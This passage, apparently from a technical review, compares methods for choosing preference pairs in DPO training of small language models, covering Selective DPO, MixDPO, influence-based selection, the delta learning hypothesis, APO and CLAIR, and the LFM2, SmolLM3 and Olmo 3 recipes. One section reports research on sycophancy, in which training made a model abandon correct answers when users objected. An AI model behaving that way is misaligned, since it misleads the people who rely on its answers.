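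A validation loss below 0.69, the value at a margin of zero, means that the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, and a higher loss means that it favours the rejected response. If a pair's loss is very high, the model has learned from the rest of the data to favour the rejected response strongly, and is not just unsure. The pair may be too subtle for the model, or the label may be wrong.

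### What the hardest pairs do

To test whether difficult pairs do harm, Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the Argilla pairs and on UltraFeedback. They compared three arrangements of the data: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to difficult, and only the easiest pairs, shuffled (60% of Argilla or 50% of UltraFeedback). They scored the models by their win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge.

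All four models did better on both datasets without the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on those pairs lowered the win rate by about 9 points on average. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones rather than from the order.

Three further experiments, all on Mistral-7B with the Argilla data, tested other explanations. In one, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them would have corrected more than it spoiled, but performance dropped. This rules out that most of the hardest pairs are mislabelled. A large minority could still be wrong, because if 30% of the labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. The labels could also be arbitrary, because reversing random labels leaves them random.

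The model might also have forgotten what it had learned from the easy pairs once the difficult ones arrived. To test this, the researchers mixed randomly drawn pairs into every batch, so that both kinds appeared throughout training. This didn't help, which makes a sudden change in the data an unlikely cause. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither removed nor delayed the decline, so badly sized updates don't explain it either.

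Label noise is still the strongest alternative explanation. Gao and colleagues print the three hardest pairs for Mistral-7B and consider two of them mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen response goes on to describe fjords and glaciers at length. Style may matter too. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected responses gush and are full of stage directions such as "giggle", but in one of the hardest pairs a gushing response is marked as chosen. A model that has learned to avoid gushing will have a high loss on that pair, and adding parameters wouldn't fix that.

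Pairs of medium difficulty fit the capacity argument better. Mistral-7B's performance began to fall around the 60% mark, where the printed examples have correct labels but require long addition or translation from Japanese into Filipino.

The full UltraFeedback dataset provides another test of the noise explanation. When the researchers used ArmoRM to find and reverse suspicious labels, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, this time judged by GPT-4-Turbo, rose by only 0.6 points for Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Llama-3-8B. Removing the difficult half of the data raised it far more. Clearly reversed labels therefore seem to explain only a small part of the harm, although ArmoRM may have missed some, and this test wouldn't have removed near-ties either. The hardest pairs are probably a mixture of bad labels and tasks beyond the model, but Gao and colleagues haven't measured the proportions.

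### Does the limit move with model size?

The claim about capacity rests mainly on one experiment. Gao and colleagues sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a parabola to the win rates from ten runs and took the peak as the best share of the data to use. This share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion, or roughly 4,500, 5,000 and 5,700 pairs.

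Fitting a parabola can produce a peak that isn't in the data. Suppose the win rate rises in proportion to $1 - e^{-kx}$, where $x$ is the share of the data used and $k$ is how quickly the model learns. This curve levels off but never falls, so extra pairs never do harm. The parabola that best fits evenly spaced points on it still peaks, at 65% of the data when $k$ is 10 and at 81% when $k$ is 3.5. A small model that only levelled off sooner than a large one could therefore produce almost the same percentages. The declines in the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters make a real peak plausible here too, but its exact position is doubtful.

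Using more of the sorted data also means training for more steps, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of harder pairs from that of longer training. It used a single dataset of about 7,000 pairs, with a reward model as the judge. The most important limitation for small models is that it tested none below 3 billion parameters. Extending the trend to 1 billion would put the best share at roughly half the data, but that is only a guess.

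Two other results suggest that mostly the same pairs are hard for models of different sizes. Pairs that were easy for the smaller Qwen models were usually easy for the larger ones. And when Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by a 3-billion-parameter one, it still benefited, though slightly less than from its own ranking. But the point in the ranking beyond which pairs are too hard to include may change with model size.

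### Selective DPO and its cost

Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Selective DPO. It ranks the pairs by validation loss, discards the hardest, and trains on the rest from easiest to hardest. For UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest 50%. On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO's win rate was 9.8 points higher than plain DPO's for Llama-3-8B and 16.4 points higher for Mistral-7B.

Three features of the study probably inflate these gains. The researchers took the scores for plain DPO from an earlier paper instead of training those models themselves. They chose the 50% cut-off using results on the same 805 prompts, although with a different judge. Selective DPO also produces longer responses, which LLM judges tend to favour. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for that bias, rose by 6.7 points for Llama and 12.0 for Mistral.

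An independent test gave much weaker results. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained models with Selective DPO on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also tried it on an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B with a different dataset. The table compares theirs with the original results. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, so the useful comparison is between the two methods within each row.

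| Test | Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Selective DPO | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, Selective DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 15.5 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 4.72 | 5.47 | 5.14 | 3.91 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 16.77 | 30.43 | 9.37 | 8.85 |
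| Pang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.60 | 5.59 | 2.38 | 3.12 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.25 | 1.12 | 19.53 | 3.25 |

The large gain on Llama-3-8B disappears after adjusting for length, so in that test it came mostly from longer answers. The result for the instruction-tuned Llama is so low that it looks like a failed run. Pang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and another of their tables gives Selective DPO's win rate on Mistral-7B as 3.73, below plain DPO. Still, gains of 10 to 16 points are not a safe expectation, especially for a model with 1 billion parameters, a size neither group tested.

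Discarding difficult pairs can also remove a whole subject from the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping the easiest 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of mathematical pairs and to conversational answers that the test's scoring didn't accept.

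The method takes several times as much computing as plain DPO. Each of the six reference models trains on half the data, which adds up to three full passes over the dataset. The final model trains on another half, bringing the total to 3.5 passes, compared with one for plain DPO. Scoring each pair three times takes three more passes, though these need less computing because the model isn't updated. Pang and colleagues put the extra time at 20 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 40 minutes to train on all of UltraFeedback. At that speed three training passes would take two hours, so their figure presumably covers only the scoring. Gao and colleagues released validation losses that others can reuse, but the ones that Pang and colleagues describe come from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A developer with a smaller model would have to compute new ones or hope that the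 ranking also holds for that model.

### Keeping the close pairs

Pang and colleagues agree that some pairs do harm under DPO, but they blame the loss function and think the pairs are worth keeping. They define a difficult pair differently, as one whose two responses received similar ratings from an LLM, so a pair's difficulty doesn't depend on the model being trained. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's rating gaps for their easy and difficult pairs overlapped heavily, so the two definitions select different data.

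When two responses are nearly alike, DPO can lower the probability of both. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, avoids this by using DPO on pairs with a clear rating gap, then ordinary SFT on the chosen responses from the close pairs. In UltraFeedback, they counted the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5 as close, out of about 61,000.

On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.42% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.37% for plain DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, it did worse than plain DPO, with 16.6% against 20.4%. The AlpacaEval 2 result also depended heavily on the cut-off for sending pairs to SFT. Sending 18,653 pairs lowered the win rate to 6.48%, and sending 30,653 lowered it to 3.80%, about where the model had been before preference training. The evidence therefore supports SFT only on a small group of very close pairs. It also comes entirely from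 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and because difficulty is defined without reference to the model, it can't show whether smaller models need easier data.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give nearly the opposite advice to Gao and colleagues. They keep only the hardest 10% of pairs, those with the smallest reward margins. They reason that DPO gives more weight to a pair when its margin is small, so these pairs should teach the model most. In their experiments, which include DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the selected pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of the comparisons.

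But Qi and colleagues measure the margins with a separate model that has already had preference training. The model they then train starts by weighting every pair equally, so the argument from weights doesn't transfer directly. They also rank margins by signed value rather than by distance from zero, so they first select the pairs that the scoring model orders wrongly. If those pairs have bad labels, the method will favour noise. Finally, they treat the selected data as suitable for any model, which Gao and colleagues deny.

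### Tests at 1 billion parameters and below

The best evidence on very small models comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. Like Gao and colleagues, they argue that a pair's value depends on the model, but they measure that value more directly. They ask whether a training step on the pair would also reduce the loss on a separate validation set. The answer comes from comparing two gradients, which are the directions in which training would move the parameters:

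$$\mathrm{influence}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\mathrm{val}})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; d)$$

Here $\ell(\theta; d)$ is the model's loss on the pair $d$, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\mathrm{val}})$ is its average loss on the validation set. If the two gradients point the same way, the influence is positive and training on the pair should improve the model's performance on other data, whereas if they point in opposite directions, training on it should make that performance worse.

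Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted the pairs into three equal groups by influence, continued training on each group separately, and tested the resulting models on 300 new pairs. Training on the low-influence group raised the test loss and led the models to favour the rejected responses on average. The high-influence group helped at first, but then the models overfitted, with very large margins on a few pairs and shrinking margins on many others. Only the middle group gave steady improvement.

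This confirms that some pairs harm a model with 1 billion parameters or fewer, but it doesn't establish that those pairs exceed the model's capacity. Zhang and colleagues think the low-influence pairs are probably noisy or ambiguous. The result still counts against the advice of Qi and colleagues, at least at this size. On Llama-3.2-1B, influence and reward margin correlated at 0.67 early in training, so the pairs with the smallest margins tended to be in the harmful group.

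Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for the 1-billion-parameter model on one H100, so the researchers turned to two faster measures. The first is a pair's reward margin after a short period of training. The second is how much lower the loss on the pair becomes when the model trains on the validation set instead. They keep a pair only if it falls in the middle range on both measures, which removes the easiest and hardest pairs. Scoring takes about five minutes, not counting the time to train the two models.

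They then used these measures to choose UltraFeedback pairs for three Pythia models and two 8-billion-parameter models. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against the same model before preference training, so 50% means no change. Choosing by both measures kept 52 to 64% of the pairs, and the random and reward-model selections were the same size. Choosing by margin alone kept 70 or 80%.

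| Model | All pairs | Random selection | Chosen by a reward model | Chosen by margin alone | Chosen by both measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 73.51 | 76.62 | 80.64 | 82.96 | 85.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.17 | 68.16 | 70.83 | 74.41 | 76.43 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.05 | 64.03 | 70.91 | 72.38 | 76.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.41 | 75.93 | 83.76 | 77.25 | 87.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.85 | 64.12 | 69.35 | 63.88 | 71.52 |

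For the small models, selecting preference pairs by both measures beat using all the pairs by 9 to 12 points. It also beat selection by an outside reward model by about 5 points, which supports the idea that a model's own behaviour is a better basis for choosing its training data. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 17.71% for Pythia-410M, a relative increase that amounts to about 12 points across their four benchmarks.

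The margin-only column is the most relevant to capacity, because margin is the measure closest to the difficulty that Gao and colleagues describe. Filtering by margin improved the three small models by 5 to 9 points and the two larger ones hardly at all, as one would expect if small models had more trouble with unsuitable pairs. However, the larger models were trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and freezes the rest, while training the Pythia models updated all their weights. The two groups also had different learning rates and different LLM judges, and no model family appears at both sizes. The pattern is suggestive, but training a single family in the same way at every size would be a much better test.

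Zhang and colleagues also compared which pairs the method selected for each model. The selections overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families, so a model's family, and not only its size, affects which pairs suit it. Different selections don't prove that a pair that helps one model would harm another. To test that, researchers would have to train each model on the pairs chosen for the others.

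Some researchers go further and suspect that a very small model can gain little from preference training, whatever pairs it is given. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained to write sonnets with SFT and then DPO. With 97 pairs, DPO raised its score for similarity to the reference text from 41.75 to 41.94. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, it brought no improvement. The study concludes that preference training works only when both the model and the dataset are large enough. But these datasets were tiny, and the comparison varied the pairs but not the model's size, so a shortage of data would explain the result just as well. Ziegler and colleagues had already changed the style of a 774-million-parameter model with 5,000 comparisons.

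## The case for contrast between responses over their quality

Choosing pairs by difficulty does not settle how good the responses need to be. Open recipes for preference training usually involve collecting responses from large models and paying for a strong judge to pick the best. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can improve without either. In their view, it learns from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta. Both responses may be worse than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen one is reliably better than the rejected one.

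### Preferring three headings to two

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count, and treated more headings as better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, initially averaged 5.9 headings per response. They then trained copies of it on responses with a fixed number of headings, using either SFT or DPO.

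| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading responses lowered the number of headings to 4.4, because the model was imitating responses with fewer headings than its own. DPO that preferred three-heading responses to two-heading ones raised it to 81.1. The DPO loss falls whenever the three-heading response gains probability relative to the two-heading one, and a general tendency to write more headings achieves that. Since the loss contains no target number, the model learned to write more headings rather than to write three. The other two DPO runs support this reading, since the count fell when the researchers reversed the labels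 and hardly moved when both responses had three headings.

The figure of 81 also shows that training can go too far. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, although nothing in the training pairs looked like that. Going further in the same direction does no harm if the responses differ in correctness. But too much detail, politeness or formatting makes a response worse, and a preference pair contains no information about where to stop.

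### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

Geng and colleagues also tried ordinary preference data, since headings are a toy case. They removed every UltraFeedback response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the 3B model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5. The gains from DPO are small, but the weak responses clearly contained something useful that the models didn't learn by imitating them.

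The main experiment used a larger model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Tülu 3 is the open recipe behind the TuluDPO dataset. Its developers generated responses with a pool of models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write every rejected one, and did not have the results judged. This avoided the cost of GPT-4o and used about 6% of the computing that Tülu 3 needed to generate responses.

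On 11 benchmarks, the model's average rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The 0.4-point gap is too small to show that either dataset is better. Qwen2.5-3B, whose responses the model was trained to prefer, averaged 57.5, almost 6 points below the trained model. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, but mathematics and truthfulness also improved considerably. The same pairing worked on OLMo-2-7B, which reached 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

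Labelling pairs by model size is crude, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, leaving about the same share of disputed labels as Djuhera and colleagues found in most open datasets. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model, its average score was 62.9, slightly lower than with the size rule. At that size, at least, using a judge to relabel pairs that already had a clear contrast did not improve the model.

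### How good the chosen response has to be

Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each resulting dataset. To measure the contrast between responses, they had GPT-4o rate samples from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps made little further difference.

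The chosen responses needed to come from a model roughly as good as the one being trained. When they came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the benchmarks, the gain shrank to 2.1 points. Above that minimum, better chosen responses added very little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and it helped more as that model got stronger.

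Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected ones from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter versions. During training, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected response is much better than what the model can write, because training then suppresses good behaviour. If they are right, a small model is at greater risk, because most models a developer might use to write its training data are better than it is.

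### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that contrast can work in a much simpler setting. A logistic-regression classifier, the student, learns from two other classifiers, the teachers. Each classifier is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the true one. For each example, training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. On average, the student therefore moves in the direction

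$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Because $\theta_c$ is closer to the truth, part of this difference always points towards the truth, however poor both teachers are. The rest of it consists of the teachers' errors, and these can do damage if they match the student's own. Training improves the student, with high probability, if

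$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Each $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the truth, with $\alpha_0$ for the student, and $s$ measures how closely the teachers' difference lines up with the student's existing errors. The condition holds when the useful signal outweighs the errors that would reinforce the student's existing mistakes. Random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help in more than 2,000 dimensions.

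The theorem covers any student that isn't already perfect, and a weak student meets its condition more easily. With the same teachers and a student that is right only 60% of the time, the formula requires only about 35 dimensions. So the mathematics gives no reason to expect contrast to fail on small models. But the "most pairs" result assumes that the teachers' errors are random relative to the student's, and language models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes. Training also has to stop at the right time, because a student trained for too long picks up the teachers' errors.

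### Removing the other differences

Responses from two different models also differ in length, layout, tone and much else, and DPO can learn any of these differences. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, Qwen2.5-3B could be prompted into answering harmful requests more easily than Qwen2.5-1.5B. After Tülu-3-8B-SFT was trained to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's responses, its average score for resisting such prompts fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the contrast between the two Qwen models explains at most part of the fall.

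One remedy is to make the two responses alike in every respect except quality. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The model in training wrote a response, and GPT-4-turbo improved it while changing as little as possible. The original became the rejected response and the revision became the chosen one. In one example, the model had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table as two out of five, and the revision corrected the number to three but kept the outline of the answer. They use "contrastive" to mean that the responses in a pair differ in few irrelevant ways, regardless of how much they differ in quality.

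Their second concern is that DPO's loss can make a good response less likely or a bad one more likely. Suppose the chosen response deserves 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, but the model usually writes responses worth 9. Raising the probability of the chosen response would then make the model worse. This is realistic, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses.

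Anchored preference optimisation (APO) lets the developer decide which way each probability should move. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times the change in log-probability of the chosen and the rejected response. The two main versions of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits data whose chosen responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers that of the rejected response further, which suits a model whose responses are already better than those in the data.

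For the pair about the blue sky, with $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO gives a loss of 0.34 whether the log-probabilities change by +2 and −7 or by −3 and −12. APO-zero gives −0.218 in the first case and −0.194 in the second, so its loss is lower when the correct explanation becomes more likely. APO-down gives −0.161 and −0.285, so its loss is lower in the second case.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested both ideas on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 32,000 prompts and four ways of making pairs. The table shows the largest change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, across 18 checkpoints saved during training.

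| How the researchers made the pairs | DPO | Better APO version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo revises the model's response (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo judges two of the model's responses | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 judged responses from other models | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a new response, preferred to the model's | −5.00 | −1.70 |

In the last row, a far stronger model wrote every chosen response, so the contrast in quality was large, but the model got worse. SFT on those same chosen responses raised the score by 2.45 points, so the responses themselves weren't the problem. A large contrast evidently isn't enough if the responses also differ in many irrelevant ways. The 7.65 points for CLAIR are less reliable, because they come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself. On a later set of questions, CLAIR's lead over judged pairs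 of the model's own responses shrank from 3 points to 0.6, and on AlpacaEval 2 it did worse than those pairs. CLAIR also needs a strong model to write the revisions, which removes most of the savings that make contrast attractive, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't try it on a small model.

### How open models have used the idea

The best-documented small model trained this way is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and can answer directly or after writing out its reasoning. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data for direct answers but needed new pairs for the reasoning mode. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and no judge ranked them. The developers trained with APO because it had scored higher than DPO in their internal tests. The model improved at mathematics, science, programming, chat and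 several other skills, but its performance on long texts fell and the developers had to repair it.

SmolLM3 was trained on pairs of contrasting responses, but its results don't show whether weak chosen responses are enough, because the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. Hugging Face also didn't publish a comparison between these pairs and pairs ranked by a judge.

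The Allen Institute for AI combined size-labelled and judged pairs for Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) states that the developers first tried to improve on their previous preference data by using better models to write the responses, but this brought no gain. Geng and Lambert (2026) explain in their talk *Research in the Wild* that the team succeeded by forcing weak models into the pool, taking the worst response as the rejected one, and adding size-labelled pairs. This strongly supports contrast in larger models, since widening the gap between responses succeeded where raising their quality had failed. The team kept both kinds of pairs because they improved different skills.

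Geng and Lambert point out that Hugging Face had arrived at a similar design for SmolLM3. They report problems in developing Olmo 3. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, presumably because they had learned from those models' responses. The chosen responses also tended to be longer, which biased the training. The higher-scoring SFT model was not always the better starting point, since a weaker one could finish far ahead after DPO.

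The trained model can also pick up habits that appear in none of the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model answers a question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training on only the size-labelled pairs, which came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, raised it to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B switches to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model apparently learned that difference from ordinary-looking responses. Both versions of APO had the same effect as DPO. Blank and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but SmolLM3's reasoning pairs came from the same two Qwen models, so it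 is worth checking SmolLM3 for the same habit.

### Tests on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters

Small models have gained much less from size-labelled pairs than the result with Tülu-3-8B-SFT would suggest. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started from the preference data for OLMo-2-1B, in which an LLM judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but regenerated the responses with five pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. The table shows how each dataset changed a model's average benchmark score, with results averaged across the five pairs. The last column is for another dataset, which used responses from nine models and no judge.

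| Model | Score before | Many models with a judge | One pair of models | Nine models, no judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-1B | 38.75 | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 35.98 | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.93 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

All four small models gained several points from the judged data and almost nothing from data produced by a single pair of models. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Curci and colleagues searched a wider range of learning rates for the single-pair data after noticing that higher rates damaged the models.

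Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models makes the right answer too easy to guess. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at the bullet points could then identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, and that 70% of the first model's responses and 20% of the second's have bullet points. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't lower that accuracy, so DPO can reduce its loss by learning the bullet points and ignoring quality. With many models, the one that favours bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes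 the rejected one, which makes the shortcut less useful.

The training records fit this account. Models ordered the two responses correctly about 27% more often with single-pair data than with judged data, yet improved less on the benchmarks. For one pair of models, Curci and colleagues could perfectly separate the chosen from the rejected answers to school mathematics problems using only formatting, such as bold text and answer markers. They didn't remove the formatting and retrain, so the evidence that it caused the poor results is indirect. They tested the explanation more directly by using nine models without a judge, which roughly doubled or tripled the gains of the three small models they tried. However, most of the improvement was in following instructions, and Qwen1.5-4B lost about 3 points on one of the two mathematics tests and one of the two programming tests.

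The nine models were roughly the ones behind the original data, so much of the remaining gap of about 2 points probably comes from the judge. That conflicts with the finding that GPT-4o's labels added nothing for Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Size alone doesn't explain the conflict, because single-pair data also did little for Mistral-7B. The choice of models may matter more, as Curci and colleagues didn't use the Qwen2.5 pair that had worked well for Geng and colleagues. In that pair's data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas in the data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. But the data from two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such bias, and it lowered OLMo-2-1B's score too.

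None of this tests the hypothesis's strongest claim on a 1-billion-parameter model, because the chosen responses in all five pairs came from models with at least 4 billion parameters. The best evidence that weak chosen responses can help a small model is still the 1.2-point gain for Llama-3.2-3B. That gain came from UltraFeedback pairs, which many models wrote and GPT-4 rated, so it doesn't show that a small model can improve without varied responses or a judge.

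Below 3 billion parameters, suitable pairs of models also become hard to find. A developer training a 1-billion-parameter model would need one model about as good as it and another that is reliably worse but still coherent enough for the comparison to be useful. Very small models often fail in uninformative ways. Responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and Geng and colleagues suspect that some of them repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Training a model to prefer almost any other response to one of these mostly teaches it not to repeat itself.

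The model in training could supply the better response itself. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which raised its average score by 0.4 points. Reversing the labels lowered the score by 0.7. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way would need only one other model, a weaker one to supply the worse responses.

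## The case for training on the small model's own responses

The small model can also write both responses, leaving only the grading to a better judge, such as a person, a reward model or a larger language model. Advocates of this approach think a model learns most from text it would produce anyway.

Advocates of training on the small model's own responses object that off-policy pairs train it on sequences it would seldom write. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model, asked why the sky is blue, starts well and then repeats itself. If much larger models wrote both responses in the pair, both are probably fluent, and training teaches the small model to prefer one fluent explanation to another. The loss doesn't directly discourage the repetition, because neither response contains it.

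Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put this into a formula. Let $f$ be $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. If each response's probability could move independently, one step of DPO would change $f$ by roughly

$$2\alpha\,\big(P_w(y \mid x) - P_{w,\theta}(y \mid x)\big)\;p(x,y)\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

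Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $P_w$ is the true chance that response $y$ beats its competitor, $P_{w,\theta}$ is the chance that the model's current probabilities imply, and $p(x,y)$ is how often the response appears in the data. If a response never appears, $p$ is zero and training does not change it. In a real language model, however, the probabilities of similar responses move together, so off-policy pairs do affect the model's own responses, but only indirectly. When Kim and colleagues trained on many pairs at once, these side effects lowered the probability of many chosen responses.

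A model that has only imitated good text has no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, so one mistake tends to lead to others, and the problem gets worse as responses get longer. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, total error grows with the square of the sequence length. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers, a 200-token response contains 2 bad tokens on average, and a 2,000-token response contains about 190.

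### How Liquid AI ranked LFM2's own responses

Liquid AI used this approach for LFM2, whose dense versions have between 350 million and 2.6 billion parameters. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, the company started with about a million conversations and sampled five responses to each from the SFT model. It added the existing responses, one for each instruction example or two for each preference pair, and had a jury of language models score the resulting six or seven responses per prompt.

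For prompts that tested instruction-following, a larger model then revised the chosen response using the CLAIR method. Like Rafailov and colleagues, Liquid AI included chosen responses from off-policy preference data in SFT, where they made up 8.2% of the mixture for the dense models.

The loss divides each response's reward by its number of tokens. With $r$ as $\beta$ times the change in log-probability and $|y|$ as the token count, one version is

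$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{r_l}{|y_l|} - m\right) - \lambda\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_w}{|y_w|}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

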